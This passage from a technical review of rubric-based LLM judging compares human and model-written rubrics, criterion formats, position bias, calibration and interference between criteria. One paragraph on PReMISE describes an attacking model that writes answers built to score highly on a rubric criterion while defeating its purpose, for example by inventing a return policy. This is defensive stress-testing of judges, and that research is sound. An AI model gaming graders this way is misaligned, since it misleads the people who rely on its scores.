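The selection of pairs affects the no-rubric column most. Two of the judges scored well below the 50% that guessing would give, because in many of the pairs the rejected answer looks better. One of the filters also selected pairs on which judge models had already reasoned badly. Any method that draws attention away from length and formatting will gain a lot on such pairs, but the gain may not carry over to ordinary ones. On the ordinary chat pairs in the OpenRubrics experiment, for example, the judge was right about 90% of the time without a rubric, and rubrics lowered its accuracy.

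The comparison between human and self-written rubrics is fairer, since both are used to judge the same pairs. But the selection still somewhat favours the human rubrics, because Zhang and colleagues looked for prompts with unstated requirements, where a thoughtful person has the most to add to the instruction.

The human rubrics might also predict the human labels for some reason other than quality. The annotators did not see the answers, so they could not simply describe the winner, as contrastive methods do. A weaker link is still possible, because the team tested some rubrics on other model answers during quality control to make sure that they separated good answers from bad ones. That may have made the rubrics more decisive than a person's first attempt, although it would not reveal which answer in a pair had won.

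The annotators may also share conventions with the people who supplied the labels. In one example, a user writes "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings" without giving an interest rate. The human rubric requires an answer to point out the missing information, avoid calculating from guessed figures and ask the user for the rate. All three criteria favour the answer that asks for the rate, which is also the labelled winner, over the one that assumes 3% and calculates. Someone else might reasonably prefer an estimate with a clearly stated assumption, and would write a rubric that favours the other answer. If annotators on such projects tend to value caution, one annotator's rubric will predict another's labels well, whether or not users value caution too.

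### Whether newer methods have narrowed the gap

On RubricBench, the bank of criteria that Sun and colleagues built nearly matched the human rubrics, scoring 82.8% against 83.1% with GPT-OSS-120B as judge. However, they trained it on about 36,600 preference pairs from HelpSteer3, one of the datasets from which RubricBench takes its pairs. They removed training examples that shared a run of 13 words with the test sets, which guards against copied prompts, but the method could still have learned the tastes of the same annotators. It also learns how much weight to give each criterion, which the human rubrics do not specify. It trailed the human rubrics most on safety, at 83.8% against 92.5%.

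Borrowing from human rubrics for other prompts closes much less of the gap. Deng, Huang and Zhao (2026), in *From Cases to Criteria*, propose RubricDuo, which indexes old criteria by the requirement they check instead of by topic. For a request for a hotel at 300 dollars in total, including fees, a restaurant rubric that checks for service charges may be more useful than a rubric for another hotel with a nightly limit. On 230 RubricBench pairs that the method had not used, a judge scored 47.1% with rubrics written from the prompt alone, 53.3% with RubricDuo and about 75% with the human rubrics. RubricDuo also beat the other automatic methods on HealthBench, but a high score on that test is weak evidence of good criteria. The test used RubricRAG's pairs of a physician's answer and a deliberately bad one, and Skalnes and colleagues found that the physicians' own rubrics favoured the physician's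 answer only about 60% of the time in pairs built this way.

Methods that need neither preference data nor human rubrics remain far behind too. Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, describe one of the more elaborate:

1. GPT-5.1 drafts five rubrics, and the system keeps the one whose criteria best separate a strong model's answers from a weak model's.
2. The system adds useful criteria from the other drafts and any requirement in the prompt that the chosen draft missed.
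3. A model writes deliberately bad answers, and a reviewer that hasn't seen the rubric lists their faults. Faults that the rubric would miss become new criteria.
4. A model writes an answer that meets every criterion so far. A reviewer lists what is still missing, and those points become criteria too.
5. The system removes criteria that the weak model meets clearly more often than the strong one, or that an evasive answer could meet.

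Steps 2 to 5 then run a second time. Tkachenko and colleagues tested the final rubrics by using them to rank eight models' answers to each prompt and comparing each ranking with the one from an expert's rubric. Across four benchmarks, the average Spearman correlation was 0.364 for the chosen draft and 0.428 for the final rubric, compared with 0.393 for the version of RRD that gives less weight to correlated criteria. In the first round, the deliberately bad answers in step 3 produced the largest single gain.

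A correlation of 0.43 is low, but it is hard to say how low because the experiment did not measure how well two experts' rubrics would agree on the same answers. According to *FinAutoRubric* (2026), the expert rubrics in the benchmark FrontierFinance list many facts that the query doesn't request, so a generated rubric can look worse for leaving them out. Still, simply asking one model for a rubric does worse than Rubricon's final version in similar tests. In *GenRubric* (2026), rubrics from the large open model Qwen3.5-397B-A17B had an average correlation of 0.289 with expert rankings on 700 queries in healthcare, finance, law and research.

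On RubricBench, Rubricon's rubrics agreed with the human label in 59.8% of the comparisons where the two answers' scores differed by more than 0.10 on a scale up to 1. About half of all comparisons met that condition. An agent that could build its rubric in any way scored 59.3%, a difference well within the margin of error. Tkachenko and colleagues did not run the human rubrics under this scoring rule, so the gap between these rubrics and human-written ones is unknown, but nothing in these results suggests that it has closed.

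*PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) builds a different kind of rubric, a single list of about 20 criteria for use with many prompts. It extracts criteria from preference pairs, merges similar ones and then repairs the list. One of the two repairs drops criteria on which the preferred answer doesn't score higher often enough. Brevity, for example, may distinguish many pairs but favour the preferred answer only half the time. This raised the judges' accuracy from 65.0% to 68.6%.

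Their other repair makes criteria harder to exploit. An attacking model writes answers meant to score highly on a criterion while violating its purpose, such as a fluent, helpful-sounding reply that invents a 60-day return period when the shop's policy is 30 days. A separate model, which doesn't see the score, checks whether the answer violates the purpose. The system then rewrites the criterion, for instance by capping the score when a fact lacks support. The share of attacks that earned a high score fell from 46.4% to 36.0%, while agreement between judges hardly changed. Roy and colleagues compared six sources of rubrics, and none was best on every measure. All six were automatic, so the study shows that generated rubrics can be improved, but it doesn't compare them with human-written ones.

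Some recent evidence suggests that the size of the gap depends on how the criteria are used. Skalnes and colleagues took GPT-5.6 Terra's answers to 105 HealthBench questions and had the model edit each answer until it met every criterion in a generated rubric. They checked how many of the physicians' criteria that the original answers had failed were met after editing. With rubrics from Opus 5, the net gain was 11% of those criteria. With rubrics from Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it was not distinguishable from zero.

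When the answers were instead edited to fail the generated rubric, they failed 55 to 70% of the physicians' criteria they had previously met. Generated rubrics were therefore much better at detecting falling quality than at guiding improvement. One likely reason is that the criteria good answers already meet tend to be obvious ones that both models and physicians write down, while the criteria they fail are more specific. When the model fixed the answers' initial failures on the generated rubric one at a time, 82 to 87% of the fixes did not change the score on the physicians' rubric.

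### Moving a rubric from one model to another

A rubric may work less well for another judge than for the model that wrote it. In *Learning to Judge*, Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026) had five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, write general criteria for four kinds of text and score outputs with them. Each model wrote about five to eight criteria per dataset, such as coherence or informativeness, with definitions and scales.

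Most of these criteria corresponded to human ones, unlike in RubricBench. But the tasks differ, since naming the general qualities of a good summary is easier than working out what a particular prompt requires. The models applied their own criteria fairly consistently, and in most cases scores with and without worked examples in the prompt agreed 70 to 90% of the time. Different models agreed less with each other, and they also agreed less with people. GPT-4o did better than Llama on both counts.

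Even when people wrote the criteria, how closely the models' scores matched human scores depended on the type of text. Correlations reached 0.8 to 0.9 for dialogue and chat, but fell to about 0.5 for news summaries and below 0.3 for biomedical summaries, where scoring depends on facts and the judge still needs to know the subject.

Some rubrics work with more than one model. In RubricBench, the same human rubrics helped seven judges by similar amounts, and Sun and colleagues report that their bank works with other judges without retraining. Whether a rubric transfers may depend on how much its criteria leave to interpretation. Two models can easily disagree about what earns a 3 out of 5 for coherence, but they are less likely to disagree about whether an answer asks for the interest rate.

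### A limit on any fixed list

Better writers and more criteria can't make a fixed list complete for every purpose. Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues (2024), in *CARMO*, prove a version of this. Let $c_1, \dots, c_n$ be fixed criteria, each of which gives a number to every pair of prompt and answer. For any such list there is a measure of true quality $R$, which varies between answers, such that

$$\min_{\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_n,\beta} \mathbb{E}\left[\left(R - \sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i c_i - \beta\right)^2\right] = \mathrm{Var}(R)$$

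The left side is the smallest average squared error that any weighted sum of the criteria can achieve, with weights $\alpha_i$ and a constant $\beta$. The right side is the error from giving every answer the same average score. For this $R$, using the rubric is no more accurate than giving every answer that average.

The criteria and the constant span a space of at most $n+1$ dimensions. If there are more than $n+1$ distinct prompt–answer pairs, the space of possible quality measures has more dimensions than that, so some $R$ is at right angles to everything in the smaller space and therefore uncorrelated with every weighted sum of the criteria.

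Suppose a rubric has two criteria, "uses technical terms" and "includes a glossary". Readers like answers that have both or neither, because technical terms need explaining and a glossary is pointless without them. If all four combinations are equally common, half of the good answers and half of the bad ones meet each criterion, so no choice of weights will give good answers a higher average score than bad ones.

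The theorem covers only weighted sums. In the example, a rule that checks whether the two verdicts are the same would identify every good answer. The theorem also establishes only that some missed $R$ exists, not that anyone cares about it. Gupta and colleagues present the result as insight into how fixed criteria can fail, not as a refutation of those criteria's performance in practice.

One argument for writing new criteria for each prompt relies on the theorem. But each new list is also finite, so the same proof applies to the possible answers to that prompt. The proof also applies to lists written by people, so the theorem can't explain why human rubrics do better than model-written ones on RubricBench. That difference comes from which criteria are on the list.

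## How a criterion is worded and scored

Two rubrics can cover the same qualities and still give different scores because their criteria are worded or scored differently. A criterion can be a yes/no question, a scale with a description of each level, or a request for a number from 1 to 5. It can apply to answers to any prompt or to only one prompt, and it can come with or without examples.

### Ways to ask whether an answer is clear

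"Is the answer clear?" is a vague criterion. For the question about cooking pasta in the mountains, a developer could rewrite it in any of these forms:

| Form | Wording |
|---|---|
| Bare score | How clear is the answer, from 1 to 5? |
| Described scale | 5: a reader can follow every step at once. 3: a reader gets the main point but has to reread some of it. 1: a reader can't tell what the answer claims. |
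| Described scale with examples | The same scale, with a sample answer for levels 1, 3 and 5. |
| General yes/no questions | Does the answer explain every technical term it uses? Does each sentence have only one possible meaning? |
| Task-specific yes/no question | Could a cook who knows no physics tell from the answer why the water is less hot? |

If a scale has only numbers, the judge must decide what separates a 3 from a 4. Describing each level settles some of that, but a single level often combines several qualities. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives a clarity scale whose top level is an explanation that is "crystal clear and completely logical". The pasta answer that gives cold mountain air as the cause is easy to read but wrong, so it fits neither the top level nor the bottom one.

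With yes/no questions, a judge can assess each quality separately but can't give partial credit. Chen and colleagues say these questions work best for instruction-following and factual accuracy, because a judge can check each item objectively. Task-specific questions leave even less to interpretation, but each new prompt needs its own set.

### Yes/no questions in place of scores

*CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed comparison of yes/no questions with 1-to-5 scores. It splits each quality into narrower parts. Fluency, for example, is split into formatting, grammar, completeness and readability. People wrote three to five questions for each quality to cover these parts, and GPT-4o added variations and more specific versions. It then removed questions that duplicated others, belonged to another quality, or did not treat "yes" as the better answer. For news summaries,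 this left 23 to 35 questions per quality. A text's score is the share of yes answers.

Lee and colleagues tested 12 judges, nine of them open models and three from the GPT-4 family, on SummEval's summaries and on chatbot replies from a collection called Topical-Chat. They compared CheckEval with G-Eval, which asks for one number per quality. To check whether any gain came only from having fewer possible answers, they also converted G-Eval's scores to yes or no, for example by counting 4 and 5 as yes. The table shows agreement among the judges in each group, measured by Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters:

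| Judges | SummEval: G-Eval | G-Eval as yes/no | CheckEval | Topical-Chat: G-Eval | G-Eval as yes/no | CheckEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Large open models | 0.16 | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| GPT models | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Small open models | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

CheckEval raised agreement substantially on summaries, and converting the scores explains only part of the gain. The gain was much smaller on chatbot replies, where the small models gained almost nothing.

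Over all 12 judges, kappa rose by 0.29 on summaries and 0.11 on chatbot replies. Both gains are smaller than the paper's headline figure of 0.45, which matches the average rise in a different measure, Krippendorff's alpha, across the groups of judges. On yes/no data with this many items, alpha and kappa should be almost equal, and for CheckEval they are. But for G-Eval's converted scores on Topical-Chat, the GPT models have a kappa of 0.52 and an alpha of 0.02. The G-Eval alphas are therefore doubtful, and so is the headline figure.

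Even the kappas may make CheckEval look better than it is, because Lee and colleagues appear to have calculated them from answers to single questions. Some questions, such as whether a summary spells every word correctly, will get a yes for nearly every text, and others will usually get a no. Judges can then agree well above chance without agreeing on which texts are better.

Correlation with human ratings avoids this problem because it uses the final scores. On SummEval, the average Spearman correlation over the 12 judges rose from 0.40 with G-Eval to 0.48 with CheckEval, and the standard deviation across judges fell from 0.10 to 0.04. Judges that had done badly with G-Eval improved the most. Mistral Small rose from 0.18 to 0.45 and GPT-4o from 0.32 to 0.50, while GPT-4 Turbo rose only from 0.51 to 0.52.

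The judges also agreed with one another more than people did. On the relevance questions, the three large open models reached a kappa of 0.88. Three people who answered the same questions for 100 summaries reached 0.53, and adding the three models to that group lowered the kappa to 0.49, so the models' shared answers evidently sometimes differed from people's. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) similarly reports that clarifying a rubric without human labels made judges agree more with one another but not with people.

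The yes/no format did worse on some poor texts. When a chatbot reply made bad use of the facts it had received, CheckEval's answers were often nearly all no, so it could not separate a weak reply from a terrible one, while G-Eval's graded scores sometimes could. Lee and colleagues also expect the format to have trouble with long texts, where one half may be coherent and the other not. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) found that checklists do not always improve judging, and that even the unhelpful items often overlap with ones people wrote.

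*ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark for AI agents that write research reports, compared scoring with two grades and with three on the same kind of criteria. Judges' agreement with people, measured by macro F1, was 0.72 to 0.76 when a criterion was either met or not, and 0.53 to 0.57 when judges could also give partial credit. Macro F1 averages a judge's accuracy over the grades, so a rare grade counts as much as a common one. Random guessing would score about 0.50 with two equally common grades and 0.33 with three, so much of the gap could come from the number of grades rather than from ambiguity in partial credit.

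Health is a harder test because even experts disagree about what makes a good answer. Lee and colleagues cite *A Scalable Framework for Evaluating Health Language Models*, by Mallinar and colleagues (2025), as an application of CheckEval to healthcare. *CQA-Eval*, by Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025), kept the graded scale but varied how much text a rater assesses at once. Six physicians rated 300 answers to patients' questions, sometimes as a whole and sometimes sentence by sentence. Agreement between physicians on correctness rose from 0.74 for whole answers to about 0.9 for sentences, while agreement on relevance fell from 0.71 to about 0.3.

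A physician can check one sentence for errors, but its relevance depends on the rest of the answer. A yes/no question that isolates a detail from its context could have the same problem. Finer instructions also raised agreement between the GPT-4o judge and the physicians by less than they raised agreement among the physicians themselves.

### Examples, context and complex criteria

Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, tested rubric changes on two tasks, with GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B as judges. The first task was scoring school essays from three assignments. Assignment 1 asked for a persuasive essay, and assignments 4 and 6 asked questions about a text. Human raters had given each essay an overall score, and other raters had scored four or five criteria such as organisation and word choice. The second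 task was instruction-following, with five model outputs for each of 50 instructions. Three experts had given each output an overall score from 1 to 5 and answered yes/no questions about the instruction's individual requirements.

Huynh and colleagues had the judges score each criterion under three conditions: the original rubric in one call, the original rubric with a separate call for each criterion, and an edited rubric. The edited rubric kept the separate calls and added three scored examples and, for essays, background from the human raters' instructions. For overall scores, they cut the essay rubrics' original 10 to 18 examples to three and added three to the instruction-following rubric, which had none.

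They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which checks whether judge and human put pairs of texts in the same order. If $C$ pairs are in the same order and $D$ in opposite orders, then without ties

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

A tau of 0.5 means that the two agree on 75% of pairs. Huynh and colleagues used a version that corrects for ties. In the table, the analytic figures for essays are averages over the criteria:

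| Task and judge | Holistic, original examples | Holistic, three examples | Analytic, one call | Analytic, separate calls | Analytic, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay 1, GPT-4o | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Essay 1, Llama | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Essay 4, GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Essay 4, Llama | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Essay 6, GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
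| Essay 6, Llama | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Instructions, GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Instructions, Llama | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.43 |

Comparing the last two columns isolates the effect of examples and context. With GPT-4o, the edited rubric did significantly better on all 13 essay criteria. With Llama, it did significantly better on two and significantly worse on three, with no significant difference on the other eight. All three losses were on assignment 1, where tau fell from 0.547 to 0.529 for organisation, from 0.547 to 0.507 for word choice and from 0.559 to 0.523 for sentence fluency. A rubric tuned on one judge may therefore need retesting before another judge uses it.

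The edits made no significant difference for either judge on the instruction-following questions, probably because the examples came from other instructions with other questions. An example essay on the same assignment shows what a 3 looks like, but a verdict on whether one text has two tables doesn't much help a judge decide whether another text uses the second person.

For overall scores, the effect of examples depended on the rubric. Cutting the number of examples to three significantly lowered GPT-4o's agreement on assignments 1 and 4 but raised it on assignment 6. Of the three, only assignment 6 had a task-specific rubric, but its examples also lacked the explanations included with the others, so it is unclear which difference mattered. Adding three examples to the instruction-following rubric raised tau for both judges, though not significantly.

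Asking about each criterion in a separate call helped Llama significantly on 11 of the 13 essay criteria. GPT-4o did better with separate calls on six criteria and with a single call on four. The largest effect was on instruction-following, where both judges heavily favoured yes when they answered all the questions together, a form of interference between criteria.

Analytic rubrics did not consistently beat holistic ones. Huynh and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's gain from the analytic rubric on assignment 1 to the complexity of that assignment's holistic rubric, which makes a judge weigh elaboration, organisation, fluency and awareness of the audience in a single score. The other assignments had simpler holistic rubrics, and the judges did about as well or better with one overall score. But the rubric's complexity doesn't explain why Llama did better with the holistic rubric on assignment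 1.

The comparison also isn't quite fair to either format, because each had its own human labels. Raters who gave overall essay scores were told to ignore spelling and grammar, while those who scored criteria had to rate them. On instruction-following, ties probably put the yes/no questions at a disadvantage, because Huynh and colleagues turned the judge's answers into graded probabilities while the human labels were plain yes or no. If they calculated tau on single questions, as their description suggests, even a perfect judge could reach only about 0.71 with equal numbers of yes and no labels. With 85% yes labels, the limit would be about 0.5.

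A strict aggregation rule lowered agreement further. To compare separate criterion scores with an overall score, Huynh and colleagues counted one essay as better only if it was at least equal on every criterion and ahead on at least one. A single misjudged criterion can therefore stop the better essay from being counted as better. On assignment 1, GPT-4o's separate scores had a tau of 0.28 with the human overall scores. Using the edited rubric, the tau was 0.40.

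GPT-4o's agreement with the experts depended more on how much the experts agreed with one another than on any of the edits. Better wording can't make the judge agree with experts who disagree among themselves. On instruction-following, GPT-4o's overall scores had a tau of 0.79 when all three experts gave the same score, 0.56 when two did and 0.22 when all three differed.

### Why a described scale works like a multiple-choice question

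When each score on a scale has a description, the judge answers a multiple-choice question by picking the description that fits best. Language models can favour options in certain positions. This bias is hard to notice in ordinary use because the options always run from 1 to 5. If a judge gives many 5s, the texts may be good or the judge may favour the last option.

Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, separated these explanations by showing each text with the five options in ten orders. Each score appeared twice in each position, so a judge with no position bias would pick each position 20% of the time, whatever the quality of the texts. They tested six open models on four datasets. The table shows how often each judge picked the first and last options on SummEval. It also shows how much averaging a judge's scores over the ten orders raised their correlation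 with human ratings, compared with averaging ten runs in the usual order. HANNA is a set of short stories.

| Judge | First option | Last option | Gain on SummEval | Gain on HANNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 27.8% | 16.8% | 0.083 | 0.075 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3% | 21.1% | 0.018 | 0.021 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.9% | 23.7% | 0.050 | −0.009 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18.4% | 22.9% | 0.011 (not significant) | 0.076 |
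| Gemma 3 12B | 21.6% | 24.3% | 0.035 | −0.004 (not significant) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11.5% | 31.4% | 0.027 | 0.070 |

With the usual order, GPT-OSS-20B's bias would lower its scores and Gemma 3 27B's bias would raise its scores. Two judges can therefore give a text different scores even if they interpret the descriptions the same way.

Shuffling the options removes the bias from the average score, but it improved agreement with people mainly for strongly biased judges. It also takes fairly little compute. Three orders gave 70% of the gain from all ten, and five gave 87%, while repeating the same order ten times gave only 8%. Random orders worked about as well as balanced ones.

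Changes to the prompt had less effect. Telling the judge to ignore the order left the bias almost unchanged, and writing the options as prose made it about 20% stronger. Adding worked examples for both ends of the scale reduced it by about a third.

For five of the six judges, the bias was strongest with either two or nine options and weaker with three or five. The two-option result may not apply to yes/no questions like CheckEval's, because the test listed two level descriptions from a longer scale, whereas each CheckEval question covers one narrow point.

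The order of the options also affected which answer won. When Xu and colleagues ranked four answers to the same prompt, averaging over the ten orders changed the winner on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and dataset. The winner changed on 21% to 38% of prompts even for GPT-OSS-120B, which had almost no position bias, so position bias can't explain all of these changes. When the answers have nearly equal scores, small variations can change the winner.

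### Fixing the rubric, requiring evidence and calibrating the score

Hong and colleagues propose RULERS, a three-stage method that controls the whole process of scoring a text without changing the judge model.

A language model first turns the human rubric into a fixed version with level descriptions, about 20 checklist items and rules for evidence. The system stores this version with a digital fingerprint and uses it for every text in the task, so the judge doesn't reinterpret the original rubric each time. The judge marks each item 0 for absent, 1 for partly present or 2 for clearly present.

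The judge has to support its marks with evidence from the text. For a claim or a spelling mistake, it quotes a sentence, and a program checks that the quotation appears in the text. For organisation it can cite a paragraph, and for overall tone it gives a short assessment with supporting passages. If no passage settles an item, the judge lowers its confidence or asks for human review. In one student essay, the judge marked "States a clear position" as 2 and quoted the opening recommendation. It marked grammar and spelling as 1 and quoted "oppurtunity of a lifetime". The program's check catches invented quotations, but not genuine ones that fail to justify the mark.

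For a quality with $m$ checklist items and marks $d_j$, the system calculates the share of available points:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{2m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} d_j$$

Five marks of 2, 2, 1, 1 and 2 give 0.8, which becomes a 5 on a scale from 1 to 6.

Calibration then adjusts for judges that are stricter or more lenient than people. A regression on 200 human-scored texts combines the scores for the separate qualities with other signals, such as the judge's confidence. The system then matches the results to the spread of human scores, so a text at the 70th percentile of the judge's scores gets the human score at the 70th percentile. The student essay scored 4, 4, 3 and 3, and calibration gave it a final score of 4, the same as the human score.

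Hong and colleagues measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises a disagreement by the square of its size. They also calibrated the simpler methods, to test whether calibration alone explained the gains. These are the results with GPT-4o mini as judge:

| Task | One overall score | One overall score, calibrated | CheckEval, calibrated | RULERS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argumentative essays | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
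| Essays by learners of English | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| Summaries | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Text written from structured data | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.61 |

Calibration helped the overall score on every task. RULERS did much better than the calibrated overall score on both sets of essays, but its lead on the other two tasks was within the margin of error. On summaries, RULERS did worse when only 100 human-scored texts were available.

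The essay results may partly reflect information that the other methods did not have. In the worked example, the calibration signals include essay length, and longer essays often get higher marks. Hong and colleagues calibrated the simpler methods using only their final scores and did not test RULERS without length.

Agreement fell on all four tasks when any one of the method's three stages was removed (the fixed rubric, the evidence or the matching to human scores). Ten of the twelve drops were less than twice the standard error, so each of those could be due to chance. The clearest drop was on text from structured data, where agreement fell from 0.61 to 0.50 without the matching step.

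## Applying the criteria one at a time or all together

A judge can apply a finished rubric in two ways. In separate application, each call contains the output and one criterion, so a rubric of $n$ criteria takes $n$ calls. In joint application, a single call contains the output and the whole rubric, and the judge returns $n$ verdicts. The pasta checklist would take four calls per answer if applied separately and one if applied jointly.

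*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents an open-source evaluation framework that judges each criterion in a separate call by default. The paper argues that a judge given several criteria at once may confuse them or let its verdict on one affect the others (a halo effect). Each judge needs its own set of calls, so three judges and ten criteria require 30 calls per output, which the framework sends in parallel to save time.

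### What separate calls cost

Judging each criterion in a separate call increases cost less than it increases the number of calls. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), Rao and Callison-Burch ran three low-priced judges on 1,021 outputs with about five criteria each, applying the criteria both separately and together. Separate application took 4.9 times as many calls but cost 1.82 times as much with GPT-5.6 Luna, 1.79 times with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 1.23 times with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

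The main reason is that the judge has to reason about every criterion and explain every verdict in either mode, and this writing made up more than half of each judge's bill. If reading the output once costs $a$ and writing one verdict costs $b$, then roughly

$$\frac{\text{cost of separate calls}}{\text{cost of one joint call}} = \frac{n(a+b)}{a+nb}$$

With ten criteria, the ratio is 1.8 if reading and writing cost the same, and 5.5 if reading costs ten times as much. Separate calls are therefore cheap for short chatbot replies but expensive for long documents. A coding agent's record of its work can run to 50,000 tokens (the word pieces that models read and write), so ten separate calls would have to read 500,000 in total.

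Prompt caching can reduce this cost. Many providers charge less for the opening of a prompt if an earlier call began with the same text. In Rao and Callison-Burch's test, the criterion came before the output, so the discount covered little more than the fixed instructions. Putting the criterion last should extend the discount to the output.

### Testing whether criteria interfere

A sound judge's verdict on a criterion should not depend on which other criteria are in the prompt. If $J(x,R)[r]$ is the verdict on criterion $r$ when the judge reads output $x$ with rubric $R$, then

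$$J(x,R)[r] = J(x,R')[r]$$

for any two rubrics $R$ and $R'$ that contain $r$. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), from a team at Peking University and Tencent, calls violations of this rule rubric interference. The team tests for it in four ways:

- **Expanding:** compare the verdict on a criterion alone with the verdict on it in a larger set.
- **Subsetting:** compare verdicts in a small set with those in a larger set that contains it.
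- **Reordering:** give the judge the same criteria in a different order.
- **Adding noise:** add criteria that belong to unrelated conversations.

The judges were four open models, Qwen3 in three sizes and Llama 3.1 8B, and the outputs came from three datasets:

| Dataset | Outputs | Criteria per output | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 500 | 2 to 32, average 11.5 | yes/no |
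| ResearchQA (scientific questions) | 1,000 | 1 to 8, average 7.5 | 0 to 4 |
| FLASK (general instructions) | 1,740 | 3 | 1 to 5 |

The team used at most ten criteria per output. They kept a tenth of each dataset for testing, so the HealthBench test set has only about 50 conversations.

On HealthBench, the largest judge, Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict on 88.7% of criteria whether it applied them one at a time or all together, but all of its verdicts matched in only 36% of conversations. Random variation can't explain the differences, because every judge gave the same verdict at least 98% of the time when the team repeated a run.

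These two figures are compatible because one changed verdict is enough to spoil a match. If each verdict has probability $p$ of staying the same, independently of the others, all $K$ verdicts stay the same with probability $p^K$. The team also tested Qwen3-32B on random subsets of the HealthBench criteria, and the results are close to this prediction:

| Criteria in the joint call | Same verdict, per criterion | Predicted full matches ($p^K$) | Observed full matches |
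|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89.5% | 80.1% | 79.6% |
| 4 | 88.2% | 60.5% | 60.0% |
| 8 | 88.4% | 37.3% | 35.0% |

The second column hardly changes, so on HealthBench a longer rubric gave more chances for at least one verdict to change without making individual verdicts much less stable. On ResearchQA, however, the average difference between Qwen3-32B's separate and joint scores rose from 0.20 points with two criteria to 0.36 with eight.

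When the team shuffled the HealthBench criteria, Qwen3-32B kept 90.0% of its verdicts, almost the same as the 89.2% it kept when they added unrelated criteria. The three tests gave similar figures on the other two datasets. Much of the interference may therefore be a general sensitivity to changes in the prompt rather than a conflict between particular criteria.

One FLASK case shows how a total can hide such changes. The task was to fill in a missing term, and the answer gave "business ethics management" without a source. Qwen3-14B gave the answer 3 for comprehension, 3 for factuality and 4 for readability when it judged each criterion separately. When it judged them together, it gave 4, 2 and 4. The total was 10 both times, but a developer reading the joint scores would conclude that factuality was the main problem.

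### Training a judge to ignore the other criteria

The same paper proposes a remedy called Self-Anchored Rubric Alignment (SARA), which trains a judge to reason in a joint call as it would about one criterion alone. It needs no human labels. Each training step works as follows:

1. The judge receives an output and its whole rubric in random order, sometimes with unrelated criteria added, and writes an analysis and a verdict for each criterion.
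2. A program splits this text into the analyses and the remaining parts, such as verdicts and formatting.
3. A second copy of the judge, the teacher, processes each analysis with only the matching criterion in its prompt. At every position in the text, it gives a probability for each possible next token.
4. Training moves the judge's own probabilities, which it computed with all the criteria present, towards the teacher's.
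5. For the verdicts and formatting, training keeps the judge close to a teacher that sees the whole rubric. Without this, the judge lost the ability to produce the required format within tens of steps.
6. The teacher's parameters move a thousandth of the way towards the judge's, so that the target changes slowly.

The quantity that training reduces is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{t \in A} D\big(p_t^{\text{all}},\, q_t^{\text{one}}\big) + \frac{0.4}{|S|}\sum_{t \in S} D\big(p_t^{\text{all}},\, q_t^{\text{all}}\big)$$

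Here $A$ contains the positions in the analyses and $S$ contains the rest. The judge's probabilities are $p$, the teacher's are $q$, and the superscript shows whether the prompt contains all the criteria or one. $D$ measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. SARA changes the reasoning and relies on the verdict to follow from it. It never uses the separate verdicts as labels.

The table shows the percentage of outputs on which all separate and joint verdicts matched, before and after training:

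| Judge | HealthBench | ResearchQA | FLASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 22 → 34 | 22 → 59 | 41 → 52 |
| Qwen3-14B | 34 → 38 | 23 → 52 | 41 → 55 |
| Qwen3-32B | 36 → 36 | 25 → 42 | 41 → 59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 → 18 | 12 → 34 | 24 → 41 |

The exception is Qwen3-32B on HealthBench, where agreement per criterion also slipped, from 88.7% to 88.1%. The team says this happened because the judge was already fairly consistent and yes/no verdicts give a weaker training signal than graded scores. But Qwen3-14B started at 87.4% on the same yes/no criteria and reached 90.3%. With about 50 test conversations, the difference between the two judges could be due to chance.

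Some of SARA's gains carry over to other data. Qwen3-14B trained on ResearchQA improved from 72.2% to 82.0% agreement per criterion on FLASK, although its share of full matches on HealthBench stayed at 34%. Gains were much smaller when the model reasoned in a free-form block before answering, because the program could not cleanly separate its analysis of each criterion. SARA also makes joint calls use more tokens, with Qwen3-32B's HealthBench evaluations growing from 466 to 762 tokens on average.

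SARA uses applying the criteria separately as an anchor because it is stable, though it may not be more accurate. The team acknowledges that seeing related criteria together can sometimes help a judge. For example, a judge that reads "states that water boils at a lower temperature" next to "names lower air pressure as the cause" may be less likely to give credit for the cause when the answer mentions only the temperature.

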